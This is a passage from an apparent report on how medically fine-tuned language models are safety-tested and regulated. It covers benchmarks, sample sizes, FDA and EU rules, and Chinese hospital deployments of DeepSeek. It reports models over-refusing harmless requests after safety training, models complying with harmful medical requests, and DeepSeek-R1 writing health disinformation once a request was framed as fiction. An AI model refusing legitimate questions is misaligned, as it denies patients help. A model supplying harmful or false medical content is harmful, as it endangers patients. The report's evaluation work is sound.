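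The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 200 answers. This agreement is high enough to establish a gap of 60 percentage points, but it leaves more doubt about the rise from 1.6% to 4.8%. MedHarm also doesn't measure whether a model refuses ordinary patients, because the researchers used harmless questions only to test separate filters.

Those filter tests show how a product can hide an unsafe model. OpenBioLLM, another medical model, gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the queries without a filter. The rate fell to 0.1% with Meta's Llama Guard filter in front of the model and to 34.0% with OpenAI's moderation filter.

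MedHarm uses single questions, but a triage assistant has to hold a conversation. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations of three turns each. The user starts with something innocent and gradually moves towards a request that breaks the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two AI judges scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

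The study includes two medical models, both called II-Medical, fine-tuned from the general model Qwen3. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 4.50, against 5.60 for the original. The 32-billion-parameter version had a larger drop, from 6.40 to 4.85. Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, which suggests that single-question tests would miss much of the problem.

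Human reviewers also scored 327 of the answers, and the AI judges differed from them by 1.5 points on average, more than the gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models. Random errors of this size mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a bias against one model's style would not. The fall is probably real, though it was measured in only one family of medical models.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) did not find a consistent decline. They had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each model 270 harmful instructions. The models could refuse or reply with structured commands for the robot. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, then checked each response against the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models violated these principles in 54.4% of cases.

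The researchers paired 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts. Across all pairs, the medical models' rates averaged 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.451). Gains in some models offset losses in others, so the small average does not show that medical training made no difference. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse than their counterparts, while the UltraMedical models did better. Google's MedGemma did worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion.

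### Why UltraMedical looks safer in one study and worse in another

UltraMedical has the largest measured loss of safety in MedHarm but improved on its base models in the robot study, and both results can be right.

The two studies had very different starting points. In MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused almost everything it should have refused, so fine-tuning could weaken its refusals a great deal. In the robot study, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that having to produce structured commands may itself weaken refusals, and cite earlier research in support. If so, the caution that UltraMedical lost in conversation was already mostly absent in the robot task before fine-tuning.

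The requests also differ. Most MedHarm prompts are requests for dangerous knowledge, which medical training may make a model better at supplying. The robot instructions are for dangerous actions, most of which need little medical knowledge. UltraMedical may also have become worse at writing valid robot commands, which would reduce the harm it did without making it more careful. Finally, one AI judge looked for unsafe medical content and the other for breaches of professional ethics.

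A similar reversal occurs within a single study by Microsoft researchers. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored answers from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (most harmful). On questions from patients, the medical model Med42 scored 2.0 and the general-purpose model Llama 3 scored 2.2. On harmful requests written from a doctor's point of view, Med42 scored worse than Llama 3, at 1.82 against 1.57. The differences are small, but they suggest that the choice of imagined user can change which model looks safer.

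One benchmark is therefore not enough to show whether medical training made a model safer. A fine-tuner that cited only the robot study could truthfully advertise UltraMedical as safer than Llama. MedHarm is more relevant than the robot study to the triage assistant, because the assistant answers in ordinary text. But a fine-tuner that supplies many manufacturers does not know what all of them will build, so it needs tests with different users, tasks and output formats.

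### Ordinary clinical errors

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Most users of a triage assistant will never make one. They are in more danger from a wrong answer to a reasonable question, which a model that refuses well can still give.

Medical training usually improves a model's exam results, but the gains do not always carry over to clinical work. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), it raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on medical question sets from 74.73% to 81.03%. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B and another medical model scored higher than their base models on exam-style questions but lower on MR-Bench, a harder test that the paper links to real clinical records.

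In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested how Qwen3-8B and a medically trained version of it respond to messy patient accounts. They gave both models each case twice, first as a tidy summary and then in a more difficult form.

- When the patient's story contradicted the test results, the original reversed 27% of its correct judgements and the medical version reversed 50%.
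- When everyday words replaced medical terms, the original changed its correct assessment of urgency in 21% of cases and the medical version in 29%.
- When only the patient's sex, age or place of residence changed, the original gave inconsistent judgements in 6 of 40 cases and the medical version in 13.

The result for everyday words is the most worrying for a triage assistant because patients write that way. But the evidence is limited, since each test had only 40 cases, clinicians at a single institution wrote them, and an AI judge scored the answers. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, although all three are in the same direction.

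*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions. The overall risk scores were almost the same, but two of the medical models made more overconfident claims. This finding is also tentative, because the three AI judges often disagreed about what counted as overconfident, clinicians had not yet checked the scoring, and in at least two of the pairs the medical and general models did not share a starting model.

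A lower risk score is not always an improvement. In that study, BioMistral, one of the medical models, scored lower for risky advice about urgency, but this may simply mean that it gave advice about urgency less often. That would be a flaw in a triage assistant, whose purpose is to advise on urgency.

Clinical skills and refusals can also move in opposite directions. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) found that MediPhi, Microsoft's medical model, got 22% of clinical arithmetic right, while the general model it came from got 75.83%, but Corbeil and colleagues found that the MediPhi models had largely kept their refusals. UltraMedical, which did so badly in MedHarm, was better than its base model at comparing and aggregating clinical numbers. A fine-tuner that tests only refusals or only clinical skill may miss the more serious fault.

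A model fine-tuned on patient records may reproduce them, a risk that the original developer cannot test for. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) measured how often models reproduced 30-token passages from their clinical training data when given the preceding text. For Med-Llama-3, the rate rose from 0.00% to 4.63% after fine-tuning on that data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on hospital notes should give it the opening of some records and check whether it completes them.

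### How to run the comparison

The comparison has five steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, with the same settings and no filters. If training started from raw weights, add the developer's Instruct version.
2. Include harmful requests, harmless requests on similar subjects and ordinary clinical cases. Some should be conversations of several turns, in the languages and output formats that customers will use.
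3. Let an AI judge score all the answers without telling it which model wrote them.
4. Ask clinicians to check every answer that the judge called unsafe, plus a random sample of the rest. They should not know which model wrote each answer either.
5. Publish both sets of results, with the number of prompts, the exact model versions and a description of any new faults. The dangerous prompts themselves can stay private.

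The harmless requests matter because a model can look safe by refusing nearly everyone. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to improve the safety of Meditron-8B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 that scored 0.57 on safety, against 0.63 for Llama itself. One round of safety training raised Meditron's score to 0.81. But a fine-tuner who checked only that score would have missed that the share of harmless requests the model refused or answered only with caution rose from 17% to 79%.

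#### How many prompts

Suppose the original model gives unsafe answers to 1.6% of harmful requests, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did in MedHarm, and the fine-tuner wants to notice a rise to 5%. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of prompts, n, that each model must answer:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0157 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.034² ≈ 430

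Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real rise to 5% four times out of five. With 430 prompts, the fine-tuner should expect about 7 unsafe answers from the original model and about 21 from one whose rate has risen to 5%.

The same formula shows what other tests would need.

| Change to detect | Prompts per model |
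|---|---|
| Unsafe answers rise from 1.6% to 3% | about 1,800 |
| Unsafe answers rise from 1.6% to 5% | about 430 |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| Inconsistent judgements rise from 15% to 42% | about 40 |

The results from Shen and colleagues are hard to interpret because, as the last row shows, 40 cases per test are enough to reliably detect only a very large change. By contrast, a few dozen prompts would have been enough to detect UltraMedical's rise to 61.2%.

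A reasonable minimum is therefore 430 harmful requests and 430 harmless ones. Because both models answer the same prompts, a statistical test that uses only the prompts where the verdict changed will usually need somewhat fewer. But the prompts must be different from one another, because asking 43 questions ten times each gives much less information. An overall rate can also hide a worse rate in one category, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 11.8% in its worst MedHarm category. A fine-tuner worried about a particular subject therefore needs enough prompts on that subject alone.

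#### What the clinicians add

An AI judge's mistakes matter most when unsafe answers are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a true unsafe rate of 1.6% will appear as about 3.6%. In the example above, an accurate judge would flag around 30 answers across the two models, few enough for clinicians to check them all.

Clinicians also need to look for faults that the judge missed. If they read 300 randomly chosen answers that it passed and find nothing unsafe, the true rate of missed faults is probably below 1%. The clinicians' time is likely to be the main expense.

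#### What to publish

Microsoft has shown that a fine-tuner can publish a safety comparison with the original model. Corbeil and colleagues tested seven MediPhi models against the general model they were built from, using harmful and harmless requests from patients, clinicians and general users. On the harmful requests written from a doctor's point of view, the average score of the final version, MediPhi-Instruct, worsened from 1.46 to 1.99. The researchers considered this a minimal change because an answer that scores 2 can still comply with the safety policy.

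That is fair for a typical answer, but an average of 1.99 could include some answers that score 4 or 5. A manufacturer needs to know how many answers scored that high, so the fine-tuner should publish the share of unsafe answers as well as the average.

### Whether any law requires the comparison

No rule in US or EU device law, or in the EU AI Act, specifically requires a fine-tuner to compare its model with the original. A fine-tuner that supplies only weights probably has no testing duties under device law, and its training uses far less computing power than the AI Act's threshold for model providers.

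Even a fine-tuner that sells its own medical device could validate the device without running the original model, because validation does not have to show what fine-tuning changed.

If a fine-tuner sells only the model, any obligation to run the comparison would most likely come from a contract, because the manufacturer can make it a condition of purchase. The written agreement under Article 25(4) of the AI Act probably would not require new tests.

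A manufacturer that downloads a free medical model such as UltraMedical lacks this bargaining power, but it can run the comparison itself because both the original and the fine-tuned weights are public.

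## Testing the finished product before launch and after each change

Even a careful comparison of the fine-tuned model with the original leaves much of the triage assistant untested, because the manufacturer then builds the rest of the product around the model. Device law already requires the manufacturer to validate the finished product, but does not specify how many test cases to use or what they should cover. The FDA's nonbinding discussion paper of August 2026 gives the fullest public outline of a plan for this testing.

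### Llama as software of unknown provenance

Most makers of medical software follow IEC 62304, an international standard for planning, building, testing and maintaining such software. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it and notified bodies generally expect manufacturers to use it.

Under IEC 62304, software belongs to class A if it cannot cause injury, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause a serious injury or death. To choose the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and counts only safeguards outside the software. The triage assistant belongs in class C, because no nurse checks its advice before the patient acts on it.

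Llama is *software of unknown provenance*, the standard's term for generally available software not developed for medical devices, or older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer may use such software in a class C product on much the same terms as in the FDA's off-the-shelf guidance. The manufacturer must identify the exact version, review any list of known faults the supplier publishes, and plan for corrections and the end of support. It must also specify what the software has to do in the product and how well.

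These steps suit ordinary software better than a language model. A manufacturer can specify that a calendar component must return the right date, but it could never list every requirement for Llama, such as "asks about breathing when a patient reports chest pain". The review of known faults may also achieve little, because Meta publishes no list of Llama's medical errors and the manufacturer can meet this requirement without learning anything. The manufacturer should start its own list with the faults that the fine-tuner found.

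In class C, the manufacturer must also decide which parts to keep separate. For example, a fixed rule that gives emergency advice for chest pain should read the patient's own message. If it reads Llama's summary instead, and the summary omits the chest pain, the safeguard fails along with the model.

### Turning a harm into a pass mark

The manufacturer has to work out the level of accuracy its product needs through risk management, usually under ISO 14971, because IEC 62304 doesn't set one. The manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and compares the result with limits it has already set. If the risk is too high, it should change the design or add a protective measure before it resorts to a warning. It must then check that each measure works.

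Suppose the manufacturer decides that the assistant may contribute to serious harm in at most one of every 10,000 emergencies. It estimates that half of the patients who are wrongly told to wait will do so, and that a fifth of those will be seriously harmed. These figures are invented, but they give a limit for the test:

dangerous advice × 0.5 × 0.2 ≤ 1 in 10,000, so dangerous advice ≤ 1 in 1,000

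The assistant must therefore give dangerous advice in no more than 0.1% of emergencies. The other two figures are hard to estimate, and a manufacturer can choose values that make the test easier to pass, so a reviewer should ask where those figures came from.

Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should follow from the product's design requirements, but the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative AI.

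### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving general information, to directing the user's actions, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Lenz compares these scales with ISO 14971, since a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when fewer people can stop it.

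Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples. A product that recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and one that advises on adjusting basal insulin ranks high, although both only give information. Among products that act without supervision, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A product that acts alone is therefore not automatically in the highest category.

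The triage assistant ranks high in risk because it tells people what to do and its mistakes can kill. The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation would develop, because a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. Sending too many people to the emergency department would also count as a fault. This matters for test design, because a test that counted only missed emergencies would give a perfect score to an assistant that told everyone to call an ambulance.

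The grid is far from usable as a rule. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants objective criteria for placing a product on it. The Chamber also fears that small differences in placement could lead to very different burdens, causing manufacturers to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the criticism is fair. It matters less for the triage assistant, which would rank high under almost any criteria.

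### Ten things to test

The FDA's paper lists ten elements for laboratory testing, which it calls benchmarking. A manufacturer would choose among them based on the product's intended use and risk. The right-hand column gives invented tests for the triage assistant.

| Element | A possible test |
|---|---|
| **Safety** | |
| Recognising emergencies | Describe a stroke gradually and count the messages before the assistant advises calling an ambulance |
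| Staying within its purpose | Plead with it for an antibiotic prescription, and check that it still answers ordinary questions |
| Admitting uncertainty | Ask about a treatment on which guidelines disagree |
| **Clinical proficiency** | |
| Clinical knowledge | Ask about a painkiller that is unsafe in pregnancy |
| Gathering information | Report "heartburn" and see whether it asks about sweating and breathlessness |
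| Handling numbers | Give a child's weight in pounds, then an impossible temperature |
| Communication | Ask people with limited reading skills what they would do next |
| **Generalizability** | |
| Reliability | Repeat a case, reword it and change the order of the symptoms |
| Patient groups | Describe the same symptoms in Thai, in dialect and for different ages |
| **Agentic conduct** | |
| Acting safely | If the assistant can book appointments, make a booking fail and see whether it notices |

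The manufacturer would fix its methods, scoring and pass marks before it ran the tests. It could use public benchmarks, but a model may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score near the top, or the questions may not reflect the product's patients. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep hidden test sets, which a model could not have seen in training.

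Under the FDA's approach, the people or AI judge scoring the answers would be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. A judge built on Llama would therefore be a poor choice for a Llama product, and it might also miss the same things the product misses.

The manufacturer also needs something to compare the answers with. WSGR lists a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of typical clinicians as options. The FDA also asks whether to compare some products with the care patients would otherwise get. The triage assistant might seem dangerous compared with an experienced nurse but helpful compared with a worried patient searching the web. Either comparison is reasonable if the product would replace that alternative, but the manufacturer should choose before it sees the results.

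### From old records to a live study

Laboratory tests cannot show how people who are ill and frightened will use a product. According to Medical Device Network, many AI devices on the US market have mainly undergone retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which the FDA says are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions. The agency therefore suggests adding *clinical confirmation* in one of five forms, which this table lists from least to most demanding.

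| Form | How it could work for the triage assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Feed it old messages from a hospital's advice line | The records do not answer the assistant's own follow-up questions |
| Shadow deployment | Run it on live messages but hide its advice from staff and patients | Nobody learns whether patients would follow the advice |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors hold full conversations with it | Actors are neither ill nor afraid |
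| Clinician adjudication | Ask clinicians to judge its advice in real cases | They may not know what happened to the patient later |
| Prospective study | Let patients use it and follow what happens to them | A study of ordinary size will miss rare failures |

Old records are a seriously limited test of this product because they contain only the patient's replies to questions the nurse asked. Suppose a patient wrote to the advice line about stomach pain, and the nurse asked about food. If the assistant asks about pregnancy instead, the record contains no reply. The manufacturer should therefore test full conversations with actors, who can answer any question.

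The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. The Chamber wants examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. A manufacturer would be wise to plan a prospective study for an assistant that advises patients directly about emergencies, since none of the other forms of testing shows whether patients understand the advice and act on it.

### What EU clinical evaluation adds

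The Medical Device Regulation requires a *clinical evaluation* for every device. The manufacturer must plan it in advance, gather all relevant clinical data, including unfavourable results and published studies, and judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The manufacturer must also consider the other options available to patients, which the FDA raises only as a question in its paper.

Under EU guidance, a software manufacturer shows that the output is linked to the patient's condition, that the software produces that output reliably, and that using it achieves the intended result in care. A good score on the FDA's ten elements would help show that the output is reliable, but would not establish that patients reach the right level of care sooner.

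The assistant's class under Rule 11 is uncertain, and it affects how much the manufacturer must spend on clinical evidence. If the assistant is in class III, the manufacturer normally has to run a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people. If it is in class IIb, other clinical data may be enough. The manufacturer could try to use data from an equivalent product already on the market, but another assistant built on Llama would rarely qualify because its prompt, search and filters would differ.

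| Step | Required in the US now | Required in the EU now | Only proposed in the FDA's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation of the finished product | Yes | Yes | A common structure of ten elements |
| Independent scoring of answers | No general rule | A notified body reviews the evidence but need not score the answers | Judges independent of manufacturer and developer |
| Clinical evidence | Depends on the product and the type of submission | Clinical evaluation, and usually a clinical investigation in class III | One of five forms, matched to the risk |
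| Checks after launch | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions; further studies if the FDA orders them | A surveillance plan and, in general, clinical follow-up | Regular re-testing, clinician review and checks for declining performance |

### How many cases are enough

The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes and offers no number of its own. A manufacturer can still calculate what a clean result proves. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in a share *p* of emergencies, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

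(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

- With no dangerous answer in 300 cases, the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or about 1%.
- For a bound of 0.1%, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 cases without a dangerous answer.

If 10,000 people with emergencies use the assistant in a year, finding no dangerous answers in 300 test cases is still compatible with about 100 dangerous answers that year. Finding none in 3,000 cases reduces that to about 10.

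All of these cases have to be emergencies, because a random sample of messages would contain too few. If only 5% of patients' messages concern an emergency, 300 random messages would contain about 15. The manufacturer also needs a separate set of minor complaints to find out how often the assistant sends people to hospital needlessly.

To pass the larger test reliably, an assistant needs a true rate of dangerous answers well below the 0.1% limit. At 0.05%, half the limit, it would still fail 78% of the time by giving at least one dangerous answer in 3,000 cases. To pass four times out of five, it would need a true rate of about one in 13,000. The manufacturer could instead plan a test that allows one dangerous answer, but would then need about 4,700 cases to establish the same bound. If the product fails and the manufacturer fixes the fault, it should retest on new cases, because it has now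 adjusted the product to the old ones.

#### Why the numbers multiply

One group of patients can have a high rate even when the bound for all patients together is low. To get a separate bound for patients who write in Thai, the manufacturer needs 300 or 3,000 emergencies in Thai. It also needs separate cases for long conversations, because the assistant may respond correctly to chest pain in the first message but fail to take it into account by the twentieth.

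| What the manufacturer wants to know | For a 1% bound | For a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| The rate for all patients together | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
| The rate in each of four patient groups | 1,200 cases | 12,000 cases |
| The same, at each of three conversation lengths | 3,600 cases | 36,000 cases |
| Answers to score if each case runs five times | 18,000 answers | 180,000 answers |

Running the same case repeatedly helps reveal faults that appear only some of the time. If the assistant mishandles a particular heart attack case one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time and five runs will miss it 59% of the time. The manufacturer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. But running 300 cases five times still covers only 300 different patients, so the bound stays at about 1%.

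Generating 180,000 answers from downloaded weights costs little, but clinicians would need 6,000 hours to score them at two minutes per answer. Even 18,000 answers would take them 600 hours, so an AI judge would have to score most of the answers.

Running the 3,600 cases is a sensible compromise. If none produces a dangerous answer, the manufacturer has an upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers of about 1% for each combination of patient group and conversation length. The bound for all patients together is slightly below 0.1%, provided the mix of cases resembles the mix of real users. Neither bound applies to kinds of patients that the test left out.

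### Keeping the same version

A manufacturer that rents a model could repeat a test every night to catch unannounced changes, as Innolitics has proposed. A manufacturer that runs a downloaded copy can keep the version it tested, which engineers call *pinning*. A pinned model also does not learn from its conversations, which avoids another regulatory problem. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that kept learning in use, according to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet.

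Even when the weights are pinned, some of the product's answers can change if the manufacturer moves to new graphics cards, compresses the model to save memory or updates the software that runs it. The manufacturer should pin the hardware, compression settings and software too, and repeat a short set of tests when any of them changes.

A pinned model's medical knowledge also goes out of date. Lenz notes that under the US quality rule, design changes after release trigger new verification. If the design never changes, this requirement never applies, however outdated the product's advice becomes. The manufacturer should therefore also repeat its tests on a fixed schedule, with new cases.

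The main disadvantage of a pinned open-weight model is that the manufacturer may never hear about a newly discovered flaw. A company that downloaded MedGemma at launch, for example, would have kept the faulty version unless it checked Google's page again. A manufacturer using Llama should assign someone to check Meta's release notes, new research on the model and public reports of incidents with similar products. Its contract with the fine-tuner should also require prompt notice of faults. IEC 62304 requires a plan for handling corrections, but it cannot compel the model's developer or fine-tuner to announce them.

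### Planning changes in advance

In the US, a manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can make some changes without a new clearance if it has a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the original product. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. According to Covington, the FDA accepted the first such plans around 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so.

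| Change to the triage assistant | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Adding a new edition of a triage guideline to the search | Probably, with new tests for the affected conditions |
| Retraining the same model on newer medical text | Possibly, if the plan specifies the data and the pass marks |
| Replacing Llama with another model | Difficult, because the manufacturer cannot describe a model that does not exist yet |
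| Reading photos of rashes | Probably not, because this would expand the intended use |

Hall Render also sees a tension between plans that specify changes in advance and generative products whose changes are hard to predict. A manufacturer might resolve this by specifying the tests instead and accepting any new model that passes them. Innolitics calls change control plans "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The idea is attractive but depends on the quality of the tests. UltraMedical did better than its base models in one safety study and far worse in another, so a plan that relied on the first study would accept a dangerous replacement.

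*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telemedicine lobby ATA Action supports such plans together with accountability for manufacturers. The FDA has not decided how strictly to control changes to generative products. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. The agency also asks whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers notice and respond to updates by an outside model developer. A manufacturer with pinned weights already has the technical control but no contract with Meta.

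In the EU, the manufacturer must tell its notified body about substantial changes, and for a class III device it needs approval before any change that could affect safety or performance. The Medical Device Regulation has no direct counterpart to the US plan. The EU AI Act comes closer, since a change generally does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned and documented it in the original assessment.

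#### Running the original tests again

Under the FDA's approach, the pre-launch test results would become the baseline for later versions. After a change, the manufacturer would test the same capabilities and compare the results. The comparison works best if the manufacturer keeps the old version and runs both side by side, because clinical guidelines change and an answer that used to be correct may now be wrong. If the manufacturer corrects the answer key, it has to rescore the old version as well.

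The original cases also become less informative with reuse. Each time developers study a failure and fix it, the product does a little better on those cases, even if it does no better with new patients. The manufacturer should hide some cases from its developers and regularly replace those hidden cases. It should also rerun all the emergency tests after even a small edit to the prompt, because the prompt can affect every answer.

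### Trading tests before launch for monitoring afterwards

The most disputed idea in the FDA's paper is that the agency might accept more uncertainty about a product before launch if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could consist of regular re-testing, independent clinicians reviewing samples of real conversations, and checks for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether AI systems could do some of this work and how to evaluate those systems.

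Innolitics argues for trading testing before launch for monitoring afterward. A study before launch covers one version and one group of patients, and a small company has to pay for it before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics sells services to companies that would save money under this proposal, but the argument is strong, because a widely used product will serve more kinds of patients in a month than a test designer could anticipate.

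MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's TEMPO pilot programme lets companies launch products without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

Lenz is sceptical that the FDA will go much further. The agency's guidance on benefits and risks already allows some questions about a product's effectiveness to be answered with data collected after launch, but in her experience officials have been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its monitoring ideas.

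Manufacturers may not accept responsibility for monitoring products after launch either. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, but device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS reported that one group commenting on an earlier draft guidance objected that it encouraged monitoring without requiring it. If the FDA relaxed the tests before launch and left monitoring voluntary, patients would get less protection at both stages. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the FDA's focus on monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, but "that's not always happening".

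Monitoring is also a weak way to find the triage assistant's worst failures, because a patient who waits at home and dies cannot file a complaint. Suppose clinicians review 100 random conversations a month, of which five concern emergencies. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in 1% of emergencies, they would need to review about 300 emergency conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer, which would take five years. They would do better to review conversations that mention warning signs and check which users later arrived at an emergency department.

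A manufacturer should not launch the assistant without knowing how often it misses emergencies. It can test this beforehand at a reasonable cost, and otherwise it would find out only from missed emergencies in real patients. The exact number of unnecessary visits the assistant causes could be left until after launch, since hospitals can count those and the manufacturer can adjust the product. Even after a good test result, it would be safer to start with a few sites and decide in advance what would make the manufacturer stop the rollout.

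Monitoring is even harder when the hospital runs the assistant on its own computers to keep patients' data in the building, because the manufacturer cannot see the conversations it is supposed to monitor. The manufacturer would need the hospital to review them or share a protected sample. Results may also vary between sites. At an FDA advisory meeting, one participant asked whether poor performance at one site should lead to a recall everywhere. The expert who answered suggested that the FDA consider giving local users their own responsibilities, including validation at each site.

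## When a hospital installs an open-weight model itself

Some hospitals download a model and build the tool themselves, as Chinese hospitals did on a large scale with DeepSeek in 2025. A hospital that does this has no manufacturer to share the work with, so it has to do the manufacturer's testing as well as its own. Often no regulator checks the results before the tool affects patients.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

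The first known installation was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports that more than 830 hospitals had followed by June, including 445 tertiary hospitals, China's top tier. The count comes mainly from hospitals' own announcements, so it doesn't show how much doctors use the model.

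The best evidence on testing comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*. They searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 installations at 48 of them. Hospitals intended 35 of these to help with diagnosis, 29 to write clinical documents, 28 to handle appointments and 23 to recommend treatment or medication.

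Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before use. Thirteen gave a result, and none described the test cases or the method. Some hospitals may have tested without announcing it, but 37 of the installations appeared within a month of the first, which left little time for thorough testing.

The hospitals that did announce results reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, whereas published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89%. One hospital reported 86% accuracy for patients' self-triage, but that figure is of little use without knowing how many of the other 14% were patients with emergencies whom the model told to wait.

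The published studies cannot fill the gap, because none of the 27 in the review tested a model as a hospital had installed it. Their median test set had 21 cases. If a model gave no dangerous answers in a test of that size, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 13%. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger review, rated two thirds of 353 studies as low quality and found no randomised trials that tracked patient outcomes.

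"DeepSeek" can also mean quite different models. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers ten early adopters outside the top 20 hospitals. Two ran the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, and eight ran versions with 70 or 32 billion. DeepSeek made those smaller versions by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers, so a hospital that announces "DeepSeek 70B" is running a modified Llama. More than half of the announcements that Jiang and colleagues found did not name a version.

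### A test on real patient records

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, tested seven models, including R1, on 50 inpatient records from ten Chinese hospitals, covering 14 specialties. Such records are harder than exam questions. Two specialists scored each answer without knowing which model had written it.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1's result |
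|---|---|
| Diagnose from the admission note | 30 of 47 fully correct (64%) |
| Extract facts from the discharge summary | 293 of 300 answers correct (98%) |
| Summarise it | 167 of 200 correct (84%) |
| Draw clinical conclusions from it | 85 of 100 correct |
| Refuse to write medical disinformation | 1 of 50 refused |

R1 tied for the best diagnostic score, but with only 47 cases its true rate could be from about 50% to 76%. Across all the models, the most common fault in partly correct answers was an incomplete diagnosis, such as naming heart failure but not the patient's high blood pressure. A doctor may find it harder to notice what is missing from a correct but incomplete diagnosis than to reject a wrong one.

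In the disinformation test, the researchers asked R1 for convincing articles supporting false or doubtful claims, such as that smoking is healthy. R1 complied with 12 of the 50 requests immediately and with 37 more when told the text was for fiction. This matters more for a chatbot on a hospital's website than for a tool that only doctors can use.

The study tested early-2025 models through their public websites, on records translated into English. A hospital's own installation works in Chinese, often with a smaller model and added local documents. Newer models would probably do better, but some hospitals may still run the old ones.

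### What Chinese experts and regulators ask

On 29 March 2025, nearly seven weeks after the first known installation, a group of doctors, lawyers and hospital managers published an expert consensus on how hospitals should deploy DeepSeek. *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals first assess their clinical needs, their technical capacity, and the legal and ethical risks. They should then test the model on real cases from varied patient groups, and use it in care only if it meets accuracy thresholds they set in advance. Staff must pass an exam before using it, and the hospital needs a backup system or a manual procedure in case it fails.

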